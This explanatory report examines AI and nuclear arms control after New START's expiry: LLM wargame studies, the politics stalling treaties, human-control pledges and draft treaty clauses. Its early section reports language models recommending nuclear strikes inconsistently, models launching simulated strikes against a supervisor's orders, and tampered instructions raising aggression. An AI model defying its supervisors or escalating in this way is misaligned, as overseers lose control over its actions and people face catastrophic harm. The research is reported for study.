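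Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to strike a rival that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent when the model was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language.

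Careful instructions can make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had Mistral-7B, a small model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each version of the game. Adding fewer than 50 words that told it to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Changing a setting to make its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent.

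Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging for a careful user but also suggest that a few sentences from a careless user, or from someone who tampered with the instructions, could make a model much more aggressive. Instructions may not always work either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

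### Why the games are weak evidence

These experiments can't show how often AI would cause escalation in a real crisis. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. His games rewarded winning. Touchent made launching the best move, and presented the problem as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

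Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how models behave, not how people do. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing the threat, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

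A real command system would have officers between a model's advice and a launch order, and they might reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so even a high rate of nuclear threats doesn't show that the models were more aggressive than experts would be. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about warning software, which sorts radar and satellite data and doesn't need a language model.

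The inconsistency is more useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on the scenarios being realistic. An officer who asks for advice once may not realize that asking again could produce the opposite answer. Jensen and colleagues used a fairly random setting. A military could make its model more consistent by using a less random one, but the model's answers could still be wrong.

### What a cap on warheads still does

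Numerical limits remain useful when militaries adopt AI decision support, but they don't address the dangers it adds. A verified ceiling still slows an arms race and lets military planners work from a known number instead of the worst case. It also limits the weapons available for a large first strike, and that limit could become more important as targeting improves.

In the earlier example, an attacker has to cover every place 100 missile trucks could have driven. Knox estimates that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on its missiles and could raise this to 2,720. With 1,370, it could cover everywhere the trucks could reach in 22 minutes of driving. With 2,720, it could cover 31 minutes of driving, which is slightly longer than a land-based missile's flight time. Without a cap, the attacker might therefore just be able to destroy every truck.

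This calculation favors the attacker by assuming it could spot all the trucks at once, fire immediately and use every missile warhead it had. But it shows how a cap can reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a country that expects some of its trucks to survive can wait before responding.

Good enough targeting would remove this protection. An attacker that could track every truck until impact and needed only two warheads per truck could destroy all 100 with 200 warheads, so a ceiling of 1,550 would be far too high to help. A cap on warheads is therefore most valuable when an attacker can find launchers but can't predict exactly where they will go.

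A cap also does little to prevent small nuclear strikes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options". Such options might need only a few warheads, so a treaty limit would not hinder software that could prepare them faster.

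A cap would not make false warnings less common either. It could limit the damage from a mistaken launch, but a country that fired only a tenth of 1,550 warheads would still launch 155. Other kinds of arms control can help more to prevent false warnings. Under the 1988 agreement that outlasted New START, the United States and Russia still notify each other before missile launches, which makes either less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

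Misplaced trust in software is harder to address by treaty. A government can tell its rival when it plans to test a missile, but it can't easily show that its officers would question a machine's advice when they have only a few minutes to decide.

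## Is AI or politics what blocks a new agreement?

None of these technical problems can hold up a treaty until the United States, Russia and China start negotiating, and by early December 2026 they had not. Officials from all three countries have blamed the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal, missile defence and each other's bad faith, but they have not given AI as a reason in any of their main statements.

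### From Putin's offer to the Shenzhen summit

On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even a public US promise. The offer included no inspections or data exchanges. But he insisted that the United States not upset the existing balance of forces, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space.

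When a reporter asked Donald Trump about the offer on 5 October, he replied, "Sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Arms Control Association's *100 Days to Expiration of Last U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Limitation Treaty*. His government never formally answered the offer. In January 2026, Trump said he would like China to join a new treaty but would make a deal with Russia alone (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Less than a month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was impossible without China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, took this as confirmation that Trump would let the limits lapse. On 5 February, as New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension.

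The two governments may have come close to a stopgap that week, when their representatives in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding to respect the limits and restart arms control talks. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but US officials did not, and neither government has announced an understanding since.

The next day in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the fullest American explanation in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He argued that New START had covered almost all deployed US nuclear forces, only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and none of China's weapons. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance with Russia because it sets deployed American weapons against Russia's whole stockpile, including warheads in storage. But he was right that the treaty left out Russia's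 non-strategic weapons and all of China's nuclear weapons.

Rubio's *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* set out three principles for replacing New START. Arms control could no longer involve only the United States and Russia, Washington would not overlook violations to get a deal, and it would negotiate from a position of strength. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He also urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer.

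Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, repeatedly explained during the year why talks had not begun. In June he acknowledged some American interest in discussing strategic stability but saw no shift in US policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). He also wanted Britain and France to take part in any talks. In August he said Russia was open to dialogue under the right conditions, as part of a wider repair of relations (RIA Novosti, *Россия открыта для диалога по стратегической стабильности, заявил Рябков*, 2026). By October he saw no basis for an arms control dialogue with Washington (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

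On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for an unprecedented three-way summit. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration included no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals.

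The promise added little. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same declaration about nuclear war in January 2022. The five have also met in a forum on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control, as Kimball points out in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). But he said the meeting could become a starting point, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

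### The war in Ukraine

Russia most consistently attributes the lack of a new agreement to its poor relationship with the United States, above all over Ukraine. During the Cold War the two countries largely kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes, a practice called compartmentalization. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is probably no longer possible. Ryabkov rejected the practice in 2023, complaining that it let Washington discuss its own concerns and ignore Moscow's.

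The United States has also linked arms control to the war in Ukraine. It broke off a strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion, and Trump has said that arms control talks might have to wait until the war ends.

The war explains Russia's refusal to readmit inspectors much better than it explains the loss of the limits. Putin offered to keep the limits while the war was still going on. He did not require the US to stop supporting Ukraine, although in 2023 he had made that a condition for returning to the full treaty. The limits lapsed because Washington did not take up the offer, and American officials mostly cited China and Russia's weapons outside the treaty as their reasons.

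Peace in Ukraine might not be enough to bring Russia back to formal talks either. Govorit Moskva's *Рябков сообщил о готовности России к диалогу с США по стратегической стабильности* reports that Ryabkov also complained of American efforts to push Russia out of energy markets. A settlement would not necessarily end those efforts, and it would leave Russia's demand about Britain and France unmet.

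### China's build-up

Rubio says China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and will pass 1,000 by 2030. *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, starts from a slightly different figure, 250 warheads in 2015. China would have to add about 100 warheads a year to go from 600 to 1,000 in four years.

China says it refuses limits because the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should cut them first. Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons. He called this "a hard thing". If they came from the US military stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, about 1,700 would remain, nearly three times as many as China has now.

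The demand is therefore less extreme than it sounds, though it is also convenient for a government that wants to keep building weapons. Arms Control Today reported that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. This could suggest flexibility, but one omission in a short speech is weak evidence.

China also ties nuclear talks to other disputes. It held one meeting on arms control with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions US trade restrictions as a reason.

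China has said much less about why it is expanding its nuclear arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists infers that it wants to counter what it sees as a growing threat from other military powers. Albertson says other countries will have to convince China that arms control isn't a "trap" that would expose it to espionage or attack.

The case that AI is partly to blame is strongest here. A government that expects a rival to find its missile trucks has reasons to build more weapons and to reveal less about them. China's new silos partly fit that explanation. Silos are easy to find, but 320 of them give an attacker that many more targets, which helps a country that can no longer rely on hiding its missiles.

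The timing fits less well, because China must have decided to build its three large silo fields before researchers found them in 2021, and so before the recent surge in AI. Chinese planners could have worried about American satellites and accurate missiles without thinking much about AI. Fear of missile defence could also have led to the decision, since more missiles are harder to shoot down. The silos alone can't show which fear mattered most.

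They do help explain why Washington is less willing to accept the old ceilings. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640 American warheads, or 41 percent of the 1,550 that New START allowed. DiNanno said the treaty's limits no longer let the United States meet its commitments to deter attacks on itself and its allies, though he did not describe US targeting. The pressure for more warheads comes from counterforce planning and would exist without AI.

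### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a missile defence system that Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most disputed part would be a fleet of satellites that ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. Russia and China criticized Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) named American missile defence as a key reason for the breakdown of New START.

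Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that the fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the United States would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit.

The number is so high because each satellite can protect only a small area at any moment. An interceptor has to reach the missile before its engines stop, and it can't set off until the system has detected the launch and chosen a target. Russia's truck-mounted Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If detection and targeting take 45 seconds, an interceptor flying at 6 kilometres per second has 141 seconds and can reach 846 kilometres. Against a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, it has 55 seconds and can reach 330 kilometres. The area an interceptor covers is proportional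 to the square of that distance, so the United States would need about 6.6 times as many interceptors against the faster-burning missile, ignoring the size of the launch area.

Russia and China could therefore defeat much of the system by building faster-burning missiles. Lair and colleagues think both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures. But military planners usually prepare for a defence that works better than expected, so even a flawed one could worry them.

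Automation could make the shield more effective. If it cut the delay from 45 seconds to 15, an interceptor could reach a Topol 1,026 kilometres away, and the United States would need about a third fewer satellites. Lair and colleagues warn that so short a delay would leave practically no time for a human decision and could lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch. AI might strengthen Russia's existing objection, although Russian officials object to the interceptors, not to the software that would control them.

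Missile defence may well be Russia's main grievance, because Putin raised it even in an offer with few other conditions. But it doesn't have to block an agreement permanently. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik because Gorbachev wanted strict limits on Reagan's planned missile shield. They signed the INF Treaty the next year without settling that dispute. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese concessions.

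### Nuclear testing and lost expertise

A dispute over nuclear testing has added to the mistrust. In late 2025 Trump told the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno said in February that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and used a technique called decoupling to weaken the seismic signal.

The organization that monitors the global test ban could not confirm this. It had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest size at which its network can reliably identify a nuclear test, so the data could not show what caused them. Inspectors might settle such disputes, but they can't visit the site because the test ban treaty has not entered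 into force.

The accusation makes it harder for American officials to argue for trusting China. But it has also given the two governments something to discuss. Their officials met quietly about it several times in 2026 on the sidelines of other meetings, though they have done much less on limits.

Lost expertise is a more practical problem. The Federation of American Scientists lists funding cuts at the State Department, the office of the director of national intelligence and the nuclear nonproliferation office of the agency that maintains US warheads. Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) adds the loss of routines and professional relationships that a government needs before negotiations start. New START took almost a year to negotiate, even though both teams had long experience with each other and could use START I as a model, and no such model exists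 for a treaty with China.

A shortage of experts could badly delay a treaty that leaders wanted, but it doesn't explain why Trump didn't answer Putin's offer. Accepting an informal freeze with no inspections would have taken very little staff work. Kimball puts more of the blame on Trump, who he says has talked about "denuclearization" since his first term but squandered repeated chances to pursue it.

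### Who blames AI?

If fear of AI were an important obstacle, we might expect officials to mention it, or at least the missile-hunting that AI could improve. One Russian official, Vorontsov (2025), raised the broader worry in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, telling a UN committee that Western countries were building up precise long-range weapons for "disarming strikes". The table compares his reasons with those in other official statements. The entries for Ryabkov and Shen come from news reports, which may leave out some of what they said.

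| Official or ministry | Main reasons given | Cites disarming strikes? | Cites AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorontsov, Russia, October 2025 | NATO policy, missile defence, weapons in space | Yes | No |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, February 2026 | US hostility, missile defence | No | No |
| DiNanno, United States, February 2026 | China's build-up, Russian weapons outside New START, violations | No | No |
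| Rubio, United States, February 2026 | China's build-up, violations | No | No |
| Shen, China, February 2026 | The United States and Russia should cut first | No | No |
| Ryabkov, Russia, June–November 2026 | US policy towards Russia, British and French weapons | No | No |

Some Russian statements are broad enough to include AI. Vorontsov called his list "far from complete". Ryabkov said after Shenzhen that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Precise missiles also need precise target locations, so better sensing would make the disarming strikes that Vorontsov described more plausible. But what Vorontsov and Ryabkov said could equally refer to drones, hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks.

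Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that guardrails on it were a good idea. Neither leader gave AI as a reason to refuse nuclear limits.

Silence is imperfect evidence, because a government that thought its missiles were exposed would have good reason not to admit it. Doing so could encourage an attack and show a rival which of its sensors were working. But Russia complains loudly about missile defence and disarming strikes, even though these complaints also imply that its deterrent might be vulnerable. It would lose little by complaining about AI too, and could use the complaint to seek concessions.

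Putin's offer to keep New START's limits is better evidence than the speeches. Russia should have wanted freedom to deploy more weapons if it already feared that AI would expose its truck-mounted missiles. It gave up little by making the offer, which lasted only a year, because its last declarations put it well below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers. But Russia was much closer to the warhead limit, and it probably would not have made the offer if it urgently needed more warheads.

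Putin may have left out inspections and data exchanges because he worried about revealing too much, but anger over Ukraine explains the choice at least as well. AI may therefore have made verification somewhat less attractive to Russia, but there is little sign that it made the numerical limits unacceptable.

AI is even less convincing as an explanation for the American position. The United States leads in many of the relevant sensors, and its officials say openly that they want more freedom to respond to two large rivals. China is the hardest case to judge, because its leaders reveal the least about their motives and its nuclear forces are smaller and easier to threaten. But China has demanded for decades that others cut their arsenals first.

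The Federation of American Scientists expects the United States and Russia to invest more in AI, missile defence and other weapons, partly because they lost a reliable source of information about each other when New START expired. If so, AI spending will rise during the deadlock even though AI didn't cause it.

### Cold War limits and new technology

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits while their missiles were improving quickly. In 1970 the United States began deploying the Minuteman III, an ICBM whose three warheads could each strike a different target. During the decade it fielded 550 of them and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles with about ten warheads each, enough to carry roughly 6,600 warheads in total. The typical miss distance of American ICBMs also fell, from more than a kilometre in the early 1960s to roughly 200 metres by about 1980.

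SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. This made the agreement easier to reach but much less effective. SALT II addressed this gap in 1979 by limiting each side to 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads. To make the limit easier to check, negotiators counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them.

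Fear of new counterforce weapons sometimes gave governments a reason to sign arms control treaties. The INF Treaty eliminated the Pershing II, an American missile in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could destroy their command posts within minutes. START I later halved the Soviet force of heavy SS-18 missiles, which American planners considered the greatest threat to their silos.

Better sensing didn't prevent agreements either. The US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in those years, and Moscow still signed SALT I and SALT II. This is the closest historical parallel to AI-enabled tracking. But Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed their submarines were. If they didn't, the case shows only that a treaty can coexist with a real vulnerability, and is weak evidence of what happens when a government fears one.

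Technology sometimes made ratification harder. Many American critics of SALT II argued that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy US silos in a first strike and that the treaty left too many of those missiles in place. This worry weakened support for the treaty, and the Senate had not yet voted on it when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended its chances of ratification.

AI is also harder to monitor than multiple warheads. American sensors could detect how many warheads a Soviet missile released in a test, but no sensor can show how well a rival's software finds trucks. Cold War negotiators also had some political advantages. Only two countries had to agree, their arsenals were roughly equal, and SALT I came with a separate treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. The Cold War therefore shows that governments can limit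 nuclear weapons while the technology for attacking them improves, but not that it would be as easy today.

### What would show that AI was decisive?

Better evidence could still change this assessment. These findings would make the strongest case for AI:

- **A private explanation.** Declassified or leaked records might show that Russian or Chinese leaders rejected a particular limit because they expected AI to find their missiles. This would count for more than any number of speeches, since governments have reasons to hide such fears in public.
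- **A change that follows the sensors.** Suppose American satellites began reliably tracking trucks and Russia or China then hardened its position, with no new political crisis to explain it. Golden Dome would complicate this test if the two systems entered service at about the same time.
- **Refusal after the other obstacles had gone.** If the war ended, Washington restricted Golden Dome and offered the deep cuts that China wants, and the others still refused to negotiate, the political explanations would look much weaker.
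- **A different price.** A government that feared AI-enabled tracking most would presumably ask for limits on radar satellites or tracking software in exchange for limits on its missiles. So far Russia has asked mainly for restraint on missile defence and a change in American policy, while China has asked for cuts.

Russia's conditional promise to respect the old ceilings may provide an early test of whether AI is blocking a new agreement. If Russia exceeded the ceilings after a breakthrough in tracking mobile missiles, while American forces stayed below them, the case that AI is the obstacle would be much stronger than it is now.

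## Can restrictions on AI be written into nuclear talks?

Even if AI isn't what keeps the United States, Russia and China from negotiating, a future nuclear agreement could still restrict it. Proposals to do this cover five things:

1. Who decides to use nuclear weapons
2. Which command functions may use AI
3. Attacks on another country's command systems, or interference with them
4. The tracking of submarines and mobile missiles
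5. The development of AI itself

So far, the major nuclear powers' promises about AI have mainly concerned who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments give up little by making such promises, but other countries have almost no way to check them. Limits on satellites or on training large AI models would give outsiders more to observe, but governments would have to give up much more.

### Promises that humans will decide

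In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They made the promise in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from building nuclear weapons.

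Paul Dean, a US State Department official, then urged China and Russia to make a similar statement, as reported in The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. At a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 60 countries signed a statement on human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) notes that the United States, Britain and France signed it, but Russia and China did not.

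On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covers the actions that inform the decision. For example, software might detect an attack, classify it as real and recommend a response, which a president then approves without anyone checking the software's work. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, because a human made the decision, but it would arguably break the 2022 promise.

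Neither statement defines human control. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and to voluntarily tell other countries how they were carrying them out.

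The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico led work on it, and the UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. Mexico assured delegates that the text created no new mechanism and would cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear powers still would not support it (transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

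The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France therefore opposed a resolution whose central principle they had already endorsed. They objected that it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, according to an analysis by the Singapore research school RSIS. The complaint has some basis, since the resolution mentions AI's possible benefits for verifying disarmament but not for reducing false alarms. Switzerland voted in favour but made a similar criticism, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better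 balance between risks and opportunities.

The complaint may not be the whole explanation, because the resolution also went further than the earlier promises. It applied human control to command systems as a whole and asked governments to publish policies on a subject they usually keep secret. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behavior.

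The United States also had a broader objection to UN rules on AI. It voted against a separate resolution on military AI that year, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The US delegation warned about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not oppose that resolution or abstain on it, so their objection to 80/23 was probably specific to nuclear weapons.

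Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states but doesn't explain why China abstained instead of voting no. China may not have wanted to oppose a text that quoted its own statement with the United States. Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems.

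### What changed in 2026

The NPT review conference that opened in April 2026 was an obvious place to turn the separate promises into a shared one, but the two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had failed to reach agreement. The Arms Control Association said in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that the five nuclear-weapon states were not negotiating on disarmament and that their regular forum was not a place for negotiations. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 briefing, the experts' dialogue that these states sponsor did not cover AI in nuclear weapons.

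Resolution 80/23 added the use of AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly's provisional agenda for autumn 2026. But an AI resolution that Russia promoted that November left out military uses, so it placed no limit on Russia's armed forces. Kommersant reported that an Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

Trump and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen the same month about AI guardrails could lead to talks but added no detail to the 2024 promise.

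Whether nuclear talks could restrict AI was still an open question in December. At a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. At a forum held just before it, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto said that governments now have to track how complex software behaves as well as interpret each other's intentions, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

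### Testing a human-control clause

Turning the promise into a treaty obligation would require more exact wording. Here is a simple draft:

> No party shall use a nuclear weapon unless an authorized person has considered the evidence and decided to use it. No party shall operate an automated system that can launch a nuclear weapon without such a decision.

The draft refers to automated systems instead of AI so that it also covers programs that follow fixed rules, which could be just as dangerous. RSIS defines AI in this context as systems trained on large datasets and excludes those that follow pre-programmed rules, so a ban on AI launches that used this definition would allow a launch by a rule-based program.

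The table applies the draft to six cases.

| Case | Does the draft allow it? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects an attack and fires back by itself | No | Other countries may not learn of the system until it fires |
| A president switches on an automatic system in a crisis, and it fires two hours later | Unclear | A person decided, but before the attack happened |
| Software loses contact with the leadership and gives an officer the power to launch | Yes | A machine chooses who decides |
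| An officer has 30 seconds to approve a strike that software recommends | Unclear | Nobody can say how long it takes to consider the evidence |
| Planning software leaves out a restrained option | Yes | The president can't choose an option that nobody presents |
| Software guides a missile after a president has ordered the launch | Yes | None, since the clause isn't meant to cover guidance |

Negotiators could fix some of these problems. They could stop a president from approving retaliation in advance by requiring any decision to retaliate to come after the attack. They could also prohibit software from transferring launch authority, but Russia might refuse because its Perimeter system reportedly does this.

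The 30-second approval is harder to prevent. A treaty could require a minimum time for deliberation, but a government with ten minutes until impact would not accept a rule that made it wait fifteen. It might accept a requirement that two different kinds of sensor detect an attack before anyone recommends a launch. That would protect against a single faulty sensor, but not against software that misread the data from both.

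Governments could offer only limited evidence of compliance. They could publish their launch policies, as the Assembly urged, brief each other's officers on the steps between a warning and a launch, and let visitors watch an exercise in which a crew has to turn keys by hand. But a visitor who saw the keys at one site could not rule out a second, automatic way to send the order. Showing every connection in the command system would reveal how to disable it, which no nuclear power would accept.

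A breach would therefore most likely be discovered through a spy or a defector, or only after a launch. The difficulty of detection matters less than it would for a limit on missiles, because cheating brings fewer benefits. Leaders usually want to keep control of their weapons. A country might automate its launches to make its threats more believable, but it would then have to tell its rivals, which would expose the breach. The main reason to automate in secret would be to guarantee retaliation if the leadership died.

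The clause would still help a government that meant to follow it. Military engineers could design systems to comply with it, and officials could reject a contractor's proposal that broke it. Zimbabwe raised a different concern in its *Explanation of the Vote After the Vote* (2025), saying that its support for human control was not a license to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could address this by stating that a human decision does not make nuclear use lawful.

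### Banning AI from some command functions

A stricter rule would keep AI out of particular jobs, whoever makes the final decision. Resolution 80/23 includes a limited version, urging governments to affirm that their systems won't initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Egypt wanted countries to address AI throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons. A treaty could fall between these two positions. For example, it could ban trained software from sending launch orders but allow it to schedule maintenance.

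The more useful a function is, the harder it would be to get a ban on it. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network found American, Chinese and Russian interest in AI for early warning, command and targeting, in a comparison reproduced in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). A ban on AI in early warning could stop countries from using software to identify faulty sensors. Exempting that software would address part of the American, British and French objection, but it would create a loophole, because a program that checks whether a sensor is working can influence whether an officer believes the warning.

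Installing a banned program would be a breach, but it would be hard to detect. ORF reports that non-nuclear states worry about this because a country that can't tell how far its rivals have automated may assume the worst. Contracts and budgets would provide some evidence, but they would reveal more about the United States, which publishes many of its military software projects, than about Russia or China. American officials might therefore object that the ban would restrict their country more than its rivals.

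### Protecting command systems from attack

A promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems would restrict what one country does to another, so it wouldn't require anyone to inspect software. It has precedents. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. New START banned interference with the satellites used to check compliance with the treaty.

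Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi proposed in 2021 that countries keep their satellites at least a set distance from each other's high-altitude satellites, some of which relay nuclear warnings and orders. Telescopes and radars on the ground could fairly easily detect a satellite that came too close, although its owner might claim that it was out of control.

Cyberattacks would be much harder to police. AI can help an intruder find flaws in a network or corrupt the data used to train warning software. The victim might never notice, and if it did, it would have to work out who was responsible and decide whether to accuse them and reveal how it had caught them. Countries also break into networks to spy, and the same access could be used later for sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would prohibit spying that governments are unlikely to give up. A ban on sabotage alone would let intruders keep access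 that they could later use to carry it out.

Some nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them in a conventional war. This problem could grow. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and data analysis could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively, according to the Arms Control Association. A treaty could list the systems that are off limits to attack, but a country would have to tell its rivals which of its systems are most important, and it might also list conventional systems to protect them.

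### Limiting the search for hidden missiles

Limits on tracking would most directly address the fear that AI makes missiles easier to find. Pimpale suggests capping satellite constellations. During the Cold War, Soviet officials proposed areas of ocean in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines.

A cap on satellites could give missile trucks much more time to move between images. If 300 radar satellites could image an area every ten minutes, 50 similar satellites would take about an hour. A truck could drive six times as far in that time, so the area it might be in would be about 36 times as large. Other countries could count the satellites from the ground, so a large breach would be obvious.

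Countries trying to verify a cap on military satellites could not see what each satellite was for. A radar satellite that maps floods can also photograph missile trucks, and its owner could change the software that analyzes the images without touching the satellite. The cap would have to include many civilian satellites, or commercial companies could sell a military the coverage it gave up under the treaty.

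Submarine sanctuaries would interfere less with civilian technology. A country would breach one by sending submarines, ships or drones into the protected area to hunt for submarines. A crew that heard a drone following its submarine would have evidence of a breach, but its government might stay silent to avoid revealing the submarine's location. A rival would also know which part of the ocean to search if war came. This might be less of a problem for Russia, which has long protected its submarines in waters near its own coast, than for the United States, whose submarines use much larger areas of ocean.

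### Why software is hard to count

Under New START, an inspector could read a missile's identifier and be sure that the same missile wasn't at another base. But a military can copy a program to a thousand computers in minutes, and each copy works as well as the original.

Inspectors could record the hash, or identifying code, of an approved program and later confirm that a computer still had that version. But even a small fix would change the hash, so inspectors would have to examine every update. They would also learn nothing about computers their hosts didn't show them.

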